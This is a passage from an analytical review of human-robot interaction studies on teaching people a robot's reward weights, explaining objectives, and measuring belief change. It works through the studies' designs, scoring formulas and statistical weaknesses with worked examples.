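Lee and colleagues told participants which features each robot's objective contained but not their weights. Besides the delivery robot, one robot crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties, and another used less energy per action on a skateboard or a marked path. The objects appeared as plain shapes and colours, which hid what they were. After watching five to seven examples per robot, participants gave the full path in each of the six new environments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Like the participants who steered through the rearranged grids, they were looking for the best path in a game, but here that was also the robot's path.

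The difficulty of an environment is 1 divided by the overlap between two sets of weights, those the learner might think the robot has and those that produce the robot's path. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis that covers these studies, explains that an item is hard if only a small proportion of the learner's beliefs lead to the right answer.

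For the test, Lee and colleagues assumed that every participant knew only whether each weight was positive or negative. They sorted the environments into five groups by overlap and drew the easy, medium and hard items from the first, third and fifth.

We can work out this overlap for a few simple delivery environments that have no recharging station. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so the researchers scale each set of weights to length 1, which makes it a point on a sphere. Let m be the penalty for mud, measured in actions. If all points with the right signs are equally likely, the angle whose tangent is m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0° and 90°. That angle is 63.4° for m = 2 and 76.0° for m = 4, so (76.0 − 63.4)/90, or 14 per cent, of the beliefs put the penalty between 2 and 4.

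| Environment | Robot's path | Beliefs that predict it | Share of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 10 extra actions to avoid it | through | m below 10 | 94% |
| One patch, 4 extra actions | through | m below 4 | 84% |
| One patch, 2 extra actions | round | m above 2 | 30% |
| Two separate patches, the first with 2 extra actions and the second with 4 | round the first, through the second | m between 2 and 4 | 14% |

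### What people got right

Participants found the best path in 86 per cent of the easy environments, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. Their confidence fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.36. Both results support the first hypothesis, that the overlap predicts how hard people find an item.

The group's earlier paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a simpler measure that ignores the learner's beliefs and counts all the weights that produce the robot's path. Across two studies with 162 people, Lee and colleagues found scores of 89, 68 and 36 per cent. These look much like the scores from the later measure based on beliefs, which was meant to be an improvement. The 2022 paper doesn't compare the two measures on the same items.

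The share of beliefs in the table also provides a benchmark that neither paper uses, because it is the score expected of someone who knows only the signs and picks the weights at random. Such a person would get items like the second one right 84 per cent of the time, so a score of 86 per cent on them would be no evidence that anyone had learned the weights. A score of 40 per cent on items like the last one would be strong evidence that people had learned them. Lee and colleagues don't report the shares for their test items, so readers can't tell how far people exceeded this benchmark.

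The other three hypotheses concerned the examples. Lee and colleagues expected people to do better, and to find the examples more informative, when the algorithm accounted for what people would expect. They also expected people to do better and with less effort when the features came step by step, and to do best when they got both. The table shows the percentage of best paths in each group.

| Examples chosen by | Features | Easy | Hard | All items |
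|---|---|---|---|---|
| learner's expectations | step by step | 91 | 45 | 68 |
| learner's expectations | all at once | 75 | 42 | 63 |
| one-action deviations | step by step | 88 | 35 | 66 |
| one-action deviations | all at once | 91 | 39 | 67 |

Choosing examples by the learner's expectations did not significantly change overall scores (p = 0.49) or how informative people found the examples (p = 0.08). It raised scores on hard items from 37 to 44 per cent (p = 0.048) and lowered them on easy items from 90 to 83 per cent (p = 0.002). Introducing features step by step had no detectable effect on scores (p = 0.18) or mental effort (p = 0.14). People who got both treatments did not score significantly higher overall, and they reported the most effort.

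Group averages show that the whole drop on easy items came from one of the two groups whose examples took people's beliefs into account. The other group, which was given the features step by step, scored 91 per cent on easy items, as high as any group. Surprising examples may therefore be confusing mainly when they involve every feature at once. The paper's abstract instead describes the drop as a downside of taking people's beliefs into account.

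Another difference was that, in two of the three tasks, Lee and colleagues gave the group that did badly examples with 70 per cent of the maximum information gain, because the most informative ones would have made its sequence shorter than the other groups'.

### Hard to know or hard to work out

The difficulty measure does not account for how much an item differs from the examples. The third environment in the difficulty table, with a two-action detour, has the same structure as the first example of the delivery robot. A person who remembers that example can answer by copying it, yet only 30 per cent of the assumed beliefs predict the correct answer. The environment with a ten-action detour is nearly the same as item (c) in the first section, which distinguished the perfect learner from the copier, but by this measure it is among the easiest items possible.

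Even the hardest item in that table may not require inference. A person who has seen the robot take a two-action detour around mud, and cross mud to save four actions, could answer by combining those two memories. In these studies, a "hard" item is one that requires precise knowledge of the weights from a person who works from them, so it does not necessarily distinguish that person from someone who relies on memory.

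Items that require precise weights also tend to require difficult planning. In the ten-action detour, a person compares a cost of 3 with a cost of 10. In the environment with two separate patches, the four sensible routes add 5, 6, 6 and 7 to the cost of the shortest path, so miscounting one tile can lead to the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people could often solve their hard items only by computing the rewards exactly. To separate the two kinds of difficulty, an experimenter could place the same two patches in an open grid and in a grid full of walls and irrelevant mud. Both grids would require the same precision, but planning would be harder in the second.

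The 2021 paper has some evidence that matching played a part. In its second study, 108 people saw five examples per task. Those who saw only highly informative examples scored 46 per cent on hard items, against 34 per cent for those whose examples progressed from easy to hard. On easy and medium items they did slightly worse, though not significantly. Lee and colleagues point out that people did best when the examples and test items were similar in difficulty, which tends to make them look alike, so some people may have been imitating the examples. Similarly, in 2022, examples that were more surprising helped on hard items but not on easy ones. All four groups' examples in 2022 carried the same total information, so a perfect learner would have done equally well in every group.

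Participants' comments support inference more than imitation. Two coders independently sorted 47 comments from the 2021 studies. Their counts were 25 and 27 for inference and 7 and 9 for imitation, and they classed the rest as unclear. But only some participants chose to comment, and Lee and colleagues note that their tutorials, which explained that features have weights, may have encouraged people to look for the weights.

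### Near misses and bad mistakes

Both papers scored each path as right or wrong. A path counted as right if it earned the same reward as the robot's, even if it took a different route. A path that earned 1 unit less than the robot's counted as wrong, the same as one that earned 10 units less.

Suppose a delivery test has six items. In four, avoiding a patch of mud takes four extra actions, so the robot goes through it. In the other two, the robot can choose between two equally short paths, one of which passes a recharging station. One participant thinks the penalty for mud is 5 instead of 3. Another knows the mud penalty but thinks recharging also carries a small penalty.

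| Mistaken belief | Right answers | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mud costs 5 | 2 of 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Recharging carries a penalty | 4 of 6 | 2 × 3.5 = 7 |

The person who is wrong about recharging gets more answers right but has more regret. Regret better reflects what each person understands here, because the one who is wrong about recharging has the sign of a weight wrong, while the other has misjudged the size of one.

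Scoring answers by regret would also change how we interpret the results on the hard items. In the environment with two separate patches, going around both or through both loses only 1 unit, whereas taking the ten-action detour around a single patch loses 7. Items that require precise weights tend to have alternatives nearly as good as the best path, so the drop from 86 to 40 per cent may come largely from answers that were only slightly worse than the correct one.

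For some purposes, a predicted path that earns almost the same reward as the robot's path is still a bad prediction. Two paths can differ by 1 unit of reward and run along opposite sides of the grid. A person who has to stay out of the robot's way needs to know which side it will take.

### Tests that also teach

After 2022 the group began testing people during the lessons as well as afterwards. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) taught the delivery and skateboard tasks to 206 people and analysed 204 of them, in three equal groups. One group only watched examples. A second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct path if they made a mistake. The third group did the same, but after a mistake they also saw a new example aimed at the misunderstanding and took further tests until they got one right. The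 median number of examples and tests combined was the same in each group, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard.

To choose the next example, the program represents the person's possible beliefs as many points, each standing for one set of weights. An example makes the points that conflict with it less likely without eliminating them, so the program can revise its estimate if the person later gives a surprising answer. When the person draws a wrong path, the program compares it with the right one to identify which trade-off they have missed. If someone draws a four-action detour around mud that the robot would cross, the program infers that they overestimate the penalty for mud and looks for an example that contradicts this belief.

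This inference assumes that a person who gives a wrong path has wrong beliefs about the weights. A person who knows the penalty for mud but miscounts the tiles, or who copies an earlier detour, will get the same extra lesson. Lee and colleagues made copying harder by choosing tests that looked unlike the examples and contained distracting objects.

At the end, everyone predicted the robot's path in six new environments per task. Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched examples, 0.29 for those who also took tests with feedback, and 0.24 for those who received the full treatment. The full treatment reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with examples alone (p = 0.027), mostly because of the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group given tests and feedback didn't differ significantly from either of the others. People's ratings of their own understanding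 didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41).

These regrets may be small in practical terms. If Lee and colleagues calculated them with the weights scaled to length 1, each action in the delivery task lowers the reward by about 0.21. The average regret of 0.18 in that task would then equal less than one wasted action per item.

Once a person has seen the correct path for a test item, that item is no longer new and becomes another example. A correct answer on a later test during the lessons is also weak evidence of transfer, because the program keeps testing until the person answers correctly. The final environments avoid both problems because participants had not seen them.

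But even in the final test, the groups differed in more than what they knew about the robot. People who took tests during the lessons had practised finding whole paths and learned from their mistakes, while the others had only watched. Practice could have made them better at counting tiles and comparing routes without making their beliefs about the weights more accurate. Much of the drop in average regret, 0.13 out of 0.18, appeared in the group that received only tests and corrections. A fairer comparison group would practise on a robot with a different objective, so that its members gained the same planning skill but learned nothing about the robot being tested.

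A delayed test can at least show whether the benefit lasts. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis from the same university, Narayan (2025) gave the group's lessons to 39 people and tested them immediately afterward. Thirty returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Some participants explained their answers during the lessons, others also corrected a wrong path, and the rest took the ordinary lessons. The first two groups gave slightly more right answers on the second test than on the first, and the third gave slightly fewer, but none of these differences was significant.

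Narayan scored both right answers and regret, reasoning that right-or-wrong scoring can be too coarse to show what people have learned. Narayan chose the wrong paths for people to correct by looking for common mistakes in the earlier participants' answers. In one delivery item, two wrong paths cut through the same amount of mud and had the same reward, and both would be best if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two actions.

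Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly talked about rewards and trade-offs, and only two mostly referred to earlier examples. The people who talked about trade-offs did better than most of the others on both measures. But the comparison groups had one to four people each, and having to explain an answer may itself prompt people to think about trade-offs.

In December 2025, the group published a journal article, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*, which extends the work from using examples alone to also communicating the reward.

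## The reward-explanation studies: stating the objective against predicting from it

In the counterfactual-teaching studies, people had to work out the weights from a robot's behaviour and then use them to predict its path. An experimenter could skip the first step by telling people the weights, or the second by asking people to state them. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT have studied both approaches. Their 2021 paper, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned a comparison of six ways to explain an objective, using four measures of whether people had understood it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) gives their results for a broad range of explanations, and *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023) tests the measures themselves. Sanneman and Shah had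 in mind a robot that is still learning what a person wants, which the person can teach more efficiently if they know its current objective.

### Telling people the weights or showing them behaviour

The 2021 plan divides explanations into *feature-space* techniques, which describe the features and weights, and *policy-space* techniques, which show what the robot does.

| Explanation | Type | What people see |
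|---|---|---|
| Direct | feature space | every feature and its weight |
| Subset | feature space | some of the features, with their weights |
| Abstraction | feature space | a few broader features that stand in for many |
| Trajectories | policy space | the best and worst trajectories under the objective |
| Policy summary | policy space | the robot's actions in states where a wrong action would lose the most reward |
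| Decomposition | policy space | how much each part of the objective contributes to the value of an action |

For the grass-and-rock robot, a direct explanation would be "grass has a penalty of 1 and rock has a penalty of 10". If the robot distinguished twenty kinds of terrain, an abstraction might group them into soft ground and hard ground. Anderson and colleagues had already tried decomposition in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an experiment with 124 people and an agent that played a simple strategy game.

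Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the weights to work better for simple objectives and displays of behaviour for complex ones. The 2022 results did not support the second prediction. Direct information was effective however many features the objective had, and abstractions supported understanding best, so the two most successful explanations both described weights. But mental workload rose when people got full or nearly full information. With complex objectives, abstractions were associated with lower workload. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports the same trade-off across a series of experiments and adds that an abstraction has to suit the domain and the user.

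But people who have just been told the weights have an advantage on any question that asks for them. The 2021 plan adds up four scores, each with a maximum of 1, and two of them come from questions about features and weights. Someone who had merely memorized the weights could get 1 on both of those, 0.5 for choosing between behaviours and 0.6 for planning one, for a total of 3.1. Someone who had only watched the robot might get 0.4 on both weight questions and 1 on both behaviour measures, for a lower total of 2.8, despite being better at predicting the robot. The plan also totals each pair of measures separately, and the behaviour total is the one that matters for transfer.

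### Asking for the weights

The plan has two direct questions. In *free response*, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and researchers note which features they mention and which they think matter more. In *feature sub-selection*, people pick the relevant features from a list that includes some the robot doesn't use, then give each a relative weight. Including unused features is valuable because a person can predict a robot correctly for a long time while believing that it uses a feature it ignores.

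Both questions use the same score:

score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H is the set of features and pairwise comparisons the person gives, and R is the robot's own set. For the delivery robot, recharging matters most (3.5), then mud (3), then each action (1), so R contains three features and three comparisons. A person who says that mud matters more than recharging, and doesn't mention actions, gets two features right and one comparison wrong. The two sets share 2 items and contain 7 distinct items in total, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29.

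The score depends only on the order of the weights. Whether the penalty for rock is 2, 5 or 10, it is larger than the penalty for grass, so a person can get a perfect score without knowing how far the robot will go to avoid a rock. In the park study, people could at least use sliders to rate how strong a preference was.

### Choosing a behaviour and planning one

In *preference elicitation*, people see two or more trajectories and choose the best one under the robot's objective. The score is the proportion they get right. As in the driving study, people only have to recognize the right trajectory. A computer picks the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the weights a person has in mind.

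A person can choose wrongly even when they have the weights right. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, show that people's feedback on behaviour can reflect their beliefs about how the environment works as well as what they want. Such beliefs could also affect how people judge behaviour by a robot's objective. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can move diagonally will misjudge the length of its routes, even if they know the exact weight on rock in its objective.

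In *best demonstration*, people produce the whole trajectory themselves. The 2021 plan scores it by regret, as a share of the best possible reward:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here ξ* is the best trajectory and ξ_H is the person's. This formula breaks down when rewards are negative. If the best path has a reward of −18 and the person's path has −19, the person scores 19/18, or 1.06, which is higher than the best path's score of 1. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) instead divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible trajectories. That solves the problem, but the score now depends on how bad the worst trajectory is. With the same best path, a path whose reward is 21 points lower scores 0.50 if the worst path has a reward of −60, and 0.96 if the worst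 has −600.

### How far the measures agree

In their 2023 validation experiment, Sanneman and Shah used four measures and then ran a *factor analysis*, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together across people. They found two components, *feature alignment*, which is how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and *policy alignment*, which is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. So a person's answers about the weights are an imperfect guide to how well they can predict behaviour.

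The split may partly reflect the format of the questions. Scores on two questions about lists of features will tend to correlate, as will scores on two questions about trajectories, even if all four questions draw on the same knowledge. Four measures also provide only six pairs to compare, which isn't much evidence for two separate components.

The 2024 study used one measure of each kind, a ranking of features by importance and best demonstration. Participants saw heat maps that simplified an objective by grouping parts of it into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped parts with similar rewards, and others grouped parts by something less relevant, such as their column in the grid. The researchers measured each map's *distortion*, the average squared error when someone predicts the true rewards from it. If both measures track understanding, scores on both should fall as distortion rises.

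In one task, 51 people steered through a 5 × 5 grid in which each square was worth between −1 and 1. In the other, 47 people collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, 45 people remained in each task. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with distortion, where −1 would mean that higher distortion always went with a lower score.

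| Task | How rewards vary | Ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | fall steadily with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Grid | at random | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Colours | smoothly with the amount of blue | −0.47 | not significant |
| Colours | in steps | −0.40 | not significant |

In the grid, better maps improved both rankings and steering, though rankings followed map quality more closely. Sanneman and colleagues think this is because steering requires an extra step, turning the objective into a plan. They note that the behaviour measures were also the weaker ones in the 2023 factor analysis. A correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for human answers and suggests that people could read the ranking almost directly from the map.

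In the colour task, the heat map covered a chart of colours, and people had to apply it to samples on a separate grid. Better maps still led to better rankings, but not to clearly better paths. The path test may have been too easy to show a difference, since some people with completely uninformative maps found the best path by guessing. The result therefore doesn't show that people understood the objective but couldn't use it.

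The levels of the two scores in the grid differ more than the correlations suggest. For a map with no distortion, the researchers' fitted lines give a best-demonstration score of about 1, the maximum, but a ranking score of only 0.35. A full ranking with k of its N pairs in the right order scores k/(2N − k), so someone who orders a long list at random gets about a third. People who steered almost perfectly therefore got ranking scores close to chance. Their scores fell too regularly with distortion for them all to have been guessing, so the low ranking score at zero distortion probably has something to do with how the researchers scored the rankings.

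### Rating one's own understanding

The simplest measure is to ask people how well they understood. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared such ratings with people's answers to a factual question about the objective. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four objectives: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked which of the four objectives each agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

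| Explanation | Picked the right goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although the description left their accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they were very confident about an answer based on the description, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. With the video, accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. So a researcher who has only the ratings can't tell whether high confidence indicates accurate predictions. In the closed-loop teaching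 study, too, people's ratings of their understanding didn't clearly reflect the improvement in their predictions.

### Wrong weights, right predictions

Towers and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people what the agent's goal is. Most earlier studies of explanations asked people to predict the agent's next action. But a reinforcement learning agent learns to maximize its total reward over a whole episode, and people can predict a single action without knowing its purpose. A direct question can also reveal a false belief that the test items don't detect, such as the belief that the penalty for rock is 5 when it is 10.

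Huang and colleagues, by contrast, chose not to ask for the weights in the driving study. A passenger may know quite well how big a gap the car needs before it will merge, but be unable to say anything sensible about the weight on squared acceleration.

Both sides are right about some people, as the example of the grass-and-rock robot shows. Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 for each grass tile it crosses and 10 for each rock tile. On both test maps, the direct route to the target crosses 8 grass tiles and 1 rock tile. The detour is all grass, with 15 tiles on map A and 19 on map B. Three people each state the penalties and predict the robot's route on each map.

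| | Stated costs (grass, rock) | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1, 10 | round (15 against 18) | across (18 against 19) |
| Ana | 3, 30 | round (45 against 54) | across (54 against 57) |
| Ben | 1, 2 | across (10 against 15) | across (10 against 19) |
| Cleo | 1, 10 | round | round |

Ana gets both predictions right although both her weights are three times the robot's, because only the ratio of the weights affects the route. Ben's weights are closer to the robot's, with a total error of 8 against Ana's 22, but he gets map A wrong. An experimenter who scores the stated weights should therefore compare ratios. Even then, people need to know the units, since the same weight is a hundred times larger when stated per metre than per centimetre.

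Cleo recites the weights correctly, but when she plans, she looks for the route with the least rock and forgets to count the grass. On map B this loses only 1 point, but if the way round had 39 grass tiles, she would still take it and lose 21. She gets one of the two maps right, the same as Ben, who doesn't know how bad rock is. Sanneman and Shah warned in 2021 that people who know all the weights may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

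*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers some evidence that the problem is real, even in a study aimed at people who train such agents. Participants chose between reward functions, some of which would lead the agent to a better policy. When they saw only the reward functions, 55 per cent of them chose no better than chance. The study was small (its reported percentages fit a group of 11), and three participants got everything right, so seeing the objective was enough for some people.

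An experimenter can learn more by asking for both the weights and the predictions. Ana's prediction on map A implies that she thinks the robot weights rock more than 7 times as heavily as grass, and her prediction on map B implies less than 11 times. Her stated ratio of 10 is consistent with both predictions. Cleo's two predictions imply a ratio above 11, which contradicts the 10 she stated. The mismatch points to a planning error, which neither her stated ratio nor her predictions alone would have revealed.

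A group that gets the weights directly, like the one in Sanneman and Shah's comparison, is useful for the same reason. Its members don't have to infer the weights, so if they remember them, most of their mistakes in predicting what the robot will do should come from planning.

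## Before-and-after studies: showing that a belief has changed

People can often predict a robot's behavior fairly well without having seen it act, because many robots do roughly what people would expect. So a high prediction score after watching a robot doesn't show that watching changed anyone's beliefs. To show that, an experimenter has to test the same people before and after they watch, or compare them with a group that doesn't watch.

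### Gain scores

The simplest measure of change is the *gain score*, the score after the examples minus the score before. Suppose three groups take a ten-item test twice. Between the two tests, one group watches a car that drives much as most people would, and another watches a car with unusual habits. The third group is tested on the unusual car but never sees it drive.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
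|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Unusual car | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Unusual car, no examples | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The first group had the highest final score but learned nothing measurable from the examples. The third group gained 2 points just by getting used to the questions, so the examples account for only 1 point of the second group's 3-point gain: (6 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 1.

An experimenter can also skip the first test, assign people at random to see examples or not, and compare final scores. This avoids drawing people's attention to particular situations in advance, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. The driving study's comparison of chosen examples with random ones isn't a test of this kind, because both groups watched the car.

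An average gain of zero can also hide real changes. If the examples lead five people from a wrong answer to the right one and five others from right to wrong, the average stays the same.

### Learning how a robot arm reaches

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested the same people before and after they watched a robot called HERB reach for a bottle on a table. HERB plans each movement by optimizing an objective with two parts. One part favours short movements, and the other keeps the arm away from obstacles.

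The bottle could stand in any of 15 places on a grid. Participants watched HERB reach for it in 13 of them, with instructions to learn how the robot moves. Both tests used the same six situations, two from each of three levels:

- Level 1 situations appeared in the examples.
- Level 2 situations kept a bottle position from the examples but changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle.
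- Level 3 situations used the two bottle positions that the examples left out.

For each situation, participants described how they expected the arm to move. They then watched three movements and picked the one that matched their expectation, or "none". The movements differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow. Some of the wrong ones resembled HERB's movement in an example, which could reveal participants who were only matching new situations to examples. Participants never found out which answers were right.

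In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa changed the cost function so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, unlike a person. The first experiment had 25 participants and the second had 24.

| Movement | Right before | Right after | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More natural | 62% | 77% | 15 points | 39% |
| Less natural | 34% | 48% | 14 points | 21% |

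Both gains were statistically significant. Dragan and Srinivasa stress that the examples failed to make the less natural movement as predictable as the other. But the gap between the two was 28 points before the examples and 29 after, so it mostly reflects what people already expected of a robot arm. Both groups improved by about the same number of points, although the group shown the less natural movement had more room to improve and so achieved a smaller share of its possible gain.

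People's choices also reflected their old expectations. Some items in the second experiment offered the more natural movement as a wrong answer. On those items, the share of people who picked HERB's actual movement rose from 29 to 43 per cent, but 48 per cent still picked the more natural one.

With the more natural movement, people did not improve on Level 3, the bottle positions they hadn't seen. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that what people learn from examples can generalize poorly. That may be right, but they found no significant difference in improvement between the levels. With only 50 answers before and 50 after at each level, the study could easily have missed a gain of 15 points by chance. The Level 3 positions were also at the limits of the task, where people had to extrapolate.

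More examples didn't help. New groups watched 21 or 29 examples of the less natural movement, and the group with 29 did worse than the others, particularly on situations it had already seen. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that these people may have remembered fewer cases and relied on a more general but less accurate idea of how HERB moves. They also say that the added examples may have been confusing, or that the drop may have been due to chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the original lessons as relying partly on repetition, and argues that people also need contrasting examples of what a robot would not do.

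Participants in the first experiment rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.76 out of 7. In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought was safe. After watching the examples, they stood about 7 inches closer, so their beliefs had changed, but eight of them were now too close.

None of these experiments had a group that took the test twice without watching HERB in between. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the first test may have prompted people to look out for the test situations, which would inflate the gain.

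The lack of such a group matters even more when the measure of change ignores direction. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people how much they trusted a robot to perform three tasks, before and after it demonstrated two others. Trust changed more for tasks similar to the demonstrations. It also changed for dissimilar tasks, which Soh and colleagues take as evidence that trust carries over between kinds of task. But they define change as the absolute difference between two ratings, which can never be negative. If half the participants raise their ratings by a point and half lower theirs by a point, the average change is 1, though average trust is the same as before.

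These ratings also concerned the robot's abilities rather than its objective. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) separates capability from intention and treats intention as the robot's willingness to take risks, which is closer to an objective. However, the study measures transfer by how similar a person's scores are across tasks, so someone who gives every task the same rating appears to transfer their beliefs perfectly.

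### Judging whether an update helped

A person who corrects a robot needs to know whether the correction improved it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid before heading to a goal tile. They told participants the reward for each part of its behaviour:

R = 4 · blue + 2 · green − 2 · red − 3 · lava − 0.1 · steps

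An agent that collects the blue and green balls and finishes in 20 steps scores 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. The researchers trained six policies in advance, each with different weights, such as a smaller penalty for lava or higher rewards for other balls.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The program then proposed whichever policy close to the current one best agreed with all their corrections so far. The new policy could perform worse than the old one, and the researchers warned participants about that. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side on one board and chose which to keep. The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups.

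| Group | What participants saw | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | a notice that the agent had changed, with no choice | 69 |
| Same | both policies on the board where they gave feedback | 62 |
| Random | both policies on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
| Salient contrast | both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Solomon and colleagues scored each choice in two ways. A choice was *locally* correct if the chosen policy did better on the feedback board, and correct *in general* if it did better on average over 18 boards.

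A new policy can easily do better on the feedback board but worse on another. Suppose the new policy gives less weight to avoiding lava. On the feedback board, it saves 5 steps and gains 0.5 points. On another board, it crosses two lava tiles to save 10 steps, for a net loss of 5 points. Someone who sees only the feedback board will keep the new policy.

The results were consistent with this. People who saw the same board made the most locally correct choices, and people who saw the salient contrast made the most choices that were correct in general. The difference was largest when the update had made the agent worse: the salient-contrast group chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, against 42.0 per cent for the same-board group, which therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. The reported test statistic matches 56 correct choices out of 77 for the salient-contrast group and 29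 out of 69 for the same-board group, but the groups had only 73 and 62 people. The test must therefore have counted several choices by the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

The salient-contrast group also ended up with better agents than the control group, averaging 9.77 against 8.11. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting their agent play. In the salient-contrast group, but not in the others, people who let their agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. Yet this group was no more satisfied with the demonstrations than the others.

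Participants judged which policy was better, but the study did not ask them to predict what either policy would do in a new situation. The general score compares a single choice with the results on 18 boards, but participants never had to say how the agent would behave on those boards. They could choose well by adding up the two scores on the board in front of them, without any belief about the weights behind either policy.

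The control group doesn't show how well people judge without a demonstration either, because its members had no choice to make. Its results show the effect of accepting every update, which improved the agent's average score 65 per cent of the time.

### When old examples mislead

An update to a robot's objective can make accurate beliefs about it false. Suppose the grass-and-rock robot had a penalty of 10 for crossing rock, and its owner lowers the penalty to 2. Someone who has watched it take detours will now expect detours it no longer takes. An exact observer who assumes that the objective never changes can't correct this mistake, because the old detours ruled out a penalty of 2, and no remaining value can explain why the robot walks over a rock to save two tiles.

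In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured the harm that outdated beliefs can do. Participants worked with an AI adviser that judged whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for checking the object themselves. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time, and people could learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. When the update introduced new kinds of error, teams did worse than with no update until people learned the new pattern.

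The payments show how this can happen. A person who knows exactly which objects the adviser gets wrong earns an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. If all the new errors fall on objects where the person has learned to trust the adviser, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted all the advice would now average 1 cent.

### Updating too little or too much

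How far one surprise should change a belief depends on how often the robot changes and how erratic it is. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this problem with coloured balls. A computer draws from an urn with mostly red balls, and before each draw there is a probability q that it switches permanently to one with mostly blue balls. A blue ball is d times as likely to come from the second urn as from the first. If the first ball is blue, Bayes' rule gives

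odds of a switch = q / (1 − q) × d

The probability of a switch is 1.5 per cent when q = 0.01 and d = 1.5, and 50 per cent when q = 0.1 and d = 9. In three experiments, Massey and Wu found that people attend mainly to the balls and too little to q and d. They over-react most when changes are rare and the signals are noisy, and under-react most when changes are common and the signals are clear. A later brain-imaging study of 30 people, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern. It measured over-reaction as the change in a person's stated probability minus the change given by Bayes' rule. If people treat robots the same way, they will over-react to one odd move by an erratic robot that rarely changes, and be slow to notice a change in a precise robot that gets frequent updates.

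People's beliefs about AI advisers often don't seem to change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether an adviser had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, the rating didn't change. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.494), but when they did move, they moved almost as far as the benchmark (0.949). So an average update of about half can come from a mixture of large changes and no change, not only from everyone updating by half.

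An unchanged answer doesn't prove an unchanged belief, as Biswas and colleagues point out. Their benchmark treats a person's starting belief p as if it came from S earlier trials:

new belief = (S · p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

With p = 0.8 and S = 10, one success raises the belief from 80 to 82 per cent, a change that many people wouldn't bother to report. One failure instead lowers it to 73 per cent, or to 40 per cent if S = 1. So an experimenter can't call a large drop an over-reaction without knowing how firmly the person held the original belief.

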